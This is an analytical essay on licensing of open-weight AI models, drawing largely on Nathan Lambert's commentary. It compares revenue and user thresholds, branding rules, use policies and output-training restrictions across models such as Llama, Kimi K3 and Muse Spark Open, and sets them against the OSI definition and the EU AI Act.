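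Nobody certifies that AI systems meet the OSI's definition. Lambert noted that the OSI reviews licences and had largely avoided the question of who would certify whole systems. A few months before his post, volunteers tried to check 13 systems against earlier drafts of the definition, but most could not finish because they could not find the documentation. The OSI took this as a reason to review only legal documents, so a regulator that adopted its definition would have to find someone else to apply it.

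Another obstacle, according to Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology sector, is that lawmakers will not adopt a definition that keeps changing (Gall, 2024, *The Open Source AI Definition*). One of the OSI's own board members called the definition stable but not permanent, and another said its implementation was certain to change (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). The OSI's website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December 2026 (OSI, 2026, *ATO 2026*).

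The OSI had hurried partly because its partners warned in 2023 that EU regulators might otherwise write a definition without them, which is more or less what happened. The EU's AI Act spares providers of open-source models some documentation duties. To qualify, providers must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or sets a threshold on the number of users. Neither text makes the exemption depend on releasing training code or the data information that the OSI requires. The act does require all providers of general-purpose models, open or not, to publish a summary of their training content.

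A Mistral model under Apache 2.0 can therefore qualify for the EU's open-source exemption without meeting the OSI's definition. Lambert was right that lawmakers would need to say which models they mean, but the EU's definition depends mainly on the licence.

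## Licence terms, from Llama 2 to revenue sharing

Many companies now write their own licences for their models. In the Harvard lecture, Lambert grouped the conditions they add into revenue gates, required branding and restrictions on use. On Interconnects, he has also discussed thresholds on the number of users and limits on using a model's outputs to train other models.

### Thresholds on users and revenue

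Llama 2's licence required a company to get a separate licence from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model came out. Meta could refuse. The clause affected only a few of the largest technology companies, and a start-up that passed 700 million users later could keep using the model under the original terms. It still broke the Open Source Definition's rule against discriminating against persons or groups, which has no exception for very large companies. The Chinese developer MiniMax later used the same kind of clause with a threshold of 100 million.

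Revenue gates affect many more companies because the thresholds are much lower. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes one from the licence for Devstral 2, a coding model that Mistral released in December 2025. The licence gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, even for running the model only for its own staff.

MiniMax counts revenue more narrowly in the licence for its 2026 model M3. A company needs written authorization once its products and services that use the model earn more than $20 million a year, and below that it only has to send a notice. These terms are looser than those for the earlier M2.7, which required authorization for any commercial use.

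The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The licence requires a "Model as a Service" company to sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot uses the term for companies that let others run or fine-tune a language model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data.

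A bank with billions in revenue can therefore build a customer-service assistant on K3 without an agreement with Moonshot, because customers reach the model only through that product. A cloud company that sells access to models needs an agreement even for a shopping assistant on its own website. The licence exempts internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wrote a nearly identical clause for GLM-5.3 in August, but set the threshold at $10 billion and required a security review instead of an agreement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, object that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", although Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese version. Moonshot doesn't define the word either, and the omission matters more in its licence because a small hosting company could easily exceed $20 million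 if the revenue of a larger group it belongs to counts.

| Model | Threshold | What counts towards it | What a company above it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 700 million monthly users | All the company's products, at the model's release | A licence from Meta |
| Devstral 2 | $20 million a month | The whole company's revenue | A separate licence, even for internal use |
| MiniMax M3 | $20 million a year | Products and services that use the model | Written authorization |
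| Kimi K3 | $20 million in 12 months | All revenue, if the company or an affiliate sells access to models | An agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 | $10 billion in 12 months | As for Kimi K3 | A security review by Zhipu |

All of these gates discriminate against a group of users. Those in K3 and GLM-5.3 also discriminate against a field of business, which the definition forbids separately. The definition's ban on royalties is less clearly relevant, because it concerns people who pass on copies, while a host keeps its copy and sells the model's answers.

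### Branding and forbidden uses

Meta requires products that use Llama 4 to display "Built with Llama". MiniMax has a similar rule for every commercial user of M3, but accepts a line in the documentation. Moonshot requires products to display "Kimi K3" prominently in the user interface, but only if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Branding is the mildest of the conditions Lambert lists. Permissive licences also require credit, in the form of a copyright notice that users must keep, and the Open Source Definition doesn't forbid this. Moonshot's version is still a problem because it treats large companies differently, and because the definition says licence terms can't depend on a particular technology or kind of interface. The earlier Kimi K2's licence was the standard MIT licence with only this rule added, and Willison said it didn't comply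 with the OSI's definition.

Acceptable use policies bind every user, whatever their size, and plainly break the rule against restricting fields of use. Llama, MiniMax M3 and the first three generations of Google's Gemma all have one. Google also reserved the right to restrict the use of Gemma remotely, although it is hard to see how it could do this when the weights are on somebody else's machine.

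K3 has no such policy and only requires users to obey the law. A small company can therefore do more with K3 than with Llama, even though K3's revenue threshold affects far more businesses than Llama's user threshold. Lambert's term "custom licences" covers both licences, but a hospital and a cloud company would rank them differently.

### Outputs and the "license loophole"

Llama 2's licence barred all users from using its outputs to improve other models, except those based on Llama 2. The ban excluded a whole field, the development of competing language models.

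In the March 2024 koan post on Interconnects, Lambert explained that nearly every company banned training other models on its models' outputs because outputs from a strong model may be the best material for building a stronger one. He thought the ban made sense for companies that sell access to their models. He expected Meta to drop it, because Meta earned its money from content and the use of its services, and so would benefit from better AI built by anyone.

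Meta did so four months later, in the licence for Llama 3.1. It let people train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distributed such a model, its name had to begin with "Llama". Llama 4's licence kept this rule in 2025. The rule is much less restrictive than a ban, but it is odd to apply it to a model that contains none of Meta's weights and was only trained on some of Llama's outputs.

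After a reader wrote to him, Lambert added that these terms have a gap, which he called the "license loophole". If a researcher accepts Meta's licence, generates a million answers with Llama 2 and uploads them to a public website, a stranger can download the answers and train a model on them without accepting the licence, and so might not be bound by the ban. Similarly, someone who trains on the GPT-4o examples that Ai2 published with Tülu 3 may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

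The loophole depends on the difference between contract and copyright. A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright can be enforced against anyone who copies a work. If a model's outputs have no copyright, its developer has little claim against someone who uses them without having agreed to the licence. Lambert pointed to a case in which the US Copyright Office refused protection for a graphic novel's images because the image generator Midjourney had made them. He also reported a growing argument that model weights are mere information, which would weaken the models' own licences.

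The loophole is less useful for companies that need examples written for a particular purpose, such as answers about their own products, because they have to run the model themselves and so accept the licence. It also doesn't protect the person who uploads the data.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest American open model by some margin, and thought that if anything held it back, it would be the licence. He found nearly every kind of restriction that Interconnects had criticised over the years, and made four complaints:

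1. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
2. Companies above a revenue threshold need a separate licence from Meta.
3. Users must agree to an acceptable use policy.
4. These conditions extend to the model's outputs and to derivatives, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely use it for synthetic data.

Lambert has described Meta's revenue threshold in two ways. In the post, he puts it at $20 million a month across a company's entire business. In the lecture five days later, he gives it as "$20M, for inference services" and lists it together with K3's. The descriptions are compatible if Meta counts all of a company's revenue but applies the threshold only to companies that sell access to the model. Otherwise, a retailer with $30 million in monthly sales would need Meta's permission for a customer chatbot under the post's description but not under the lecture's.

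Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert reads model licences for a living, so his two descriptions of this one support his complaint that it is too complex. He adds, though, that it permits internal research and applications.

The fourth complaint is the most serious for people who train models. Llama 3.1 set only one condition for models trained on its outputs, that their names include "Llama". If all of Muse's conditions apply to models trained on its outputs, a developer who trains a small model on Muse's answers may have to pass on the use policy and the revenue gate too. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but a cautious legal department can't rely on that.

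### Which models get permissive licences

Several recent models have none of these conditions, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's small Muse Glimmer, which are all under Apache 2.0. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, from 2025, is similarly permissive but covers weights, data and code together. A single licence of this kind would have suited the first OLMo, whose data had a separate, stricter licence.

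In September 2026, Brand and Lambert described a split between American and Chinese developers over licensing. Many Chinese developers had chosen MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025, after DeepSeek replaced its custom licence with MIT for its R1 model. In 2026, Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers adopted more restrictive terms.

The pattern lasted about five weeks, until Meta released Muse Spark Open. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model with about a trillion weights. Florian Brand, who writes and podcasts with Lambert, described its licence as the "now more and more common" revenue-sharing kind, with an additional acceptable use policy.

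Size explains the split better than nationality. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Mistral put the 24-billion-weight version of Devstral under Apache 2.0 and the 123-billion-weight version under its revenue gate. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but its largest, with 2.4 trillion weights, has a custom licence. This is probably because people can run small models on their own computers, whereas most users of a very large model pay a host, and the developer can ask the host for a share of that money. DeepSeek, however, has released very large models under MIT.

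Companies have become more careful with the label "open source" as their licences have become stricter. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and never describing its licence as open source. Meta, which called Llama 2 open source in 2023, now calls Muse Spark Open "open-weight" too.

### Whether complex licences cost adoption

Lambert has long argued that custom terms drive users away. In May 2025, Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* called the Llama and Gemma licences very restrictive compared with Chinese ones, and said they were likely to stop some IT departments from approving the models. A month earlier, Willison had written that Llama's licence was becoming a liability now that the model had good competitors, and could be the deciding factor in choosing another model.

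The same Interconnects post weakens the argument. Its main claim is that many Western companies avoided Qwen and DeepSeek, despite their permissive licences, because they worried about Chinese influence on the outputs and hidden flaws in code. Lambert asked readers to trust his hearsay on this, and named OLMo among the models that could benefit.

By October 2026 he had concluded that licences "haven't been the determining factor of AI adoption", though he thought this could change. He also reported that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. A developer's nationality therefore seems to matter a good deal, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the licence.

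Usage figures don't settle the question. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page on Hugging Face showed 5.35 million downloads in early 2026, although the model's licence includes the branding rule. But hardly any of those downloads can have been for products large enough to fall under the rule, and automated systems often download the same model many times. A better test would compare one model under two licences. DeepSeek's change to the MIT licence comes close, but R1 was also a much better model than its predecessor.

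Companies' own choices are more informative. Google used a custom licence for three generations of Gemma and then dropped it, which suggests it saw drawbacks. Meta also dropped its custom licence for Muse Glimmer but returned to one for its larger model, presumably because it expected the revenue to be worth more than the users it would lose.

The licence terms have not deterred hosts either. Seven providers offered K3 on the platform OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, and Meta announced Muse Spark Open with a similar number of hosting platforms. The terms may still cost users money. Most of K3's hosts charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts for Meta's model the day after its release, all charging the same prices. Under Apache 2.0, hosts owe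 the developer nothing and can undercut each other. The identical prices could reflect the hosts' agreements with the developers, though the hosts might also have matched each other at launch.

Lambert's two statements can both be true, because a licence can put off some IT departments without determining which models do well overall. The newer revenue thresholds also apply mostly to hosts, so a company that runs K3 for its own staff has less to worry about than it did with Llama 2.

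### Compliance and the courts

Lambert says that almost no one complies with branding rules and that they "largely have never stuck". He gives no count, and compliance with Llama's naming rule is mixed. Ai2 published its Tülu 3 models under names that begin with "Llama-3.1-Tulu-3", as the licence requires. DeepSeek called one of its models "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B", which contains "Llama" but doesn't begin with it.

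Revenue gates are easier to enforce than limits on training with a model's outputs. Hosts advertise their models and prices, so Moonshot can see who is selling access to K3. By July it was already getting agreements from American companies. Proving that somebody trained a model on another model's outputs is far harder, especially if the data passed through several hands.

According to Lambert, much of this has not been tested in court. Judges would have to decide whether copyright covers model weights, and whether downloading a file amounts to accepting a contract. Until they do, companies can't be sure the terms are enforceable. Careful ones will obey them anyway, perhaps unnecessarily, while others will ignore them and risk breaching a binding contract. Lambert warned of that risk in 2024, when he wrote that people normally did not follow these terms and that this "could bite users later".

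### Paying for open weights

The best argument for revenue sharing is that somebody has to pay for training. According to Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnected, when K3 was released, Moonshot and other Chinese developers of open models could earn money only by selling access through their own servers, while other hosts sold the same models and paid the developers nothing.

Closing the model wasn't attractive either. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and did so badly that the company published the weights of later ones, and those models made it known in the United States. Moonshot also had too little computing power to serve everyone, and paused new sign-ups after K3's launch. It therefore needed other hosts, and the licence lets it earn something from them. The newsletter calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that sells access to models exceeds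 it.

A developer that can't charge hosts may also decide not to publish its best model. Alibaba had tried offering its most advanced Qwen only through its own cloud, and Brand and Lambert were surprised when it began to release its largest models under a custom licence. The licence may have made that release possible, although Alibaba could have had other reasons. If the licence did make it possible, the realistic alternative to a revenue condition is sometimes not releasing the weights at all, so Lambert's comparison with Apache 2.0 is too favourable to his side.

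The argument is weaker for Meta and Amazon, which have other large businesses to pay for training. Lambert thinks Amazon wants good models to be cheap and widely available because it sells its own chips, which would give it little reason to charge other hosts. He is also more convincing when he calls complex licences an unnecessary strategic risk for companies trying to win back users, a description that fits Meta better than Moonshot.

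Revenue sharing also carries a political risk for Chinese developers. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading published weights as an exempt transfer of information, which the US government could not easily forbid. A contract with Moonshot, however, is plainly a transaction. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts would have to stop dealing with it, and the company could lose the American revenue that the licence was meant to raise to pay for K3.

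Nobody outside these companies knows how much money the agreements bring in. In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* said it was uncertain whether Chinese developers' ways of earning money from open weights would work in the long term. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) still wanted to ask the developers whether revenue sharing was working for them, and didn't know whether such licences would last.
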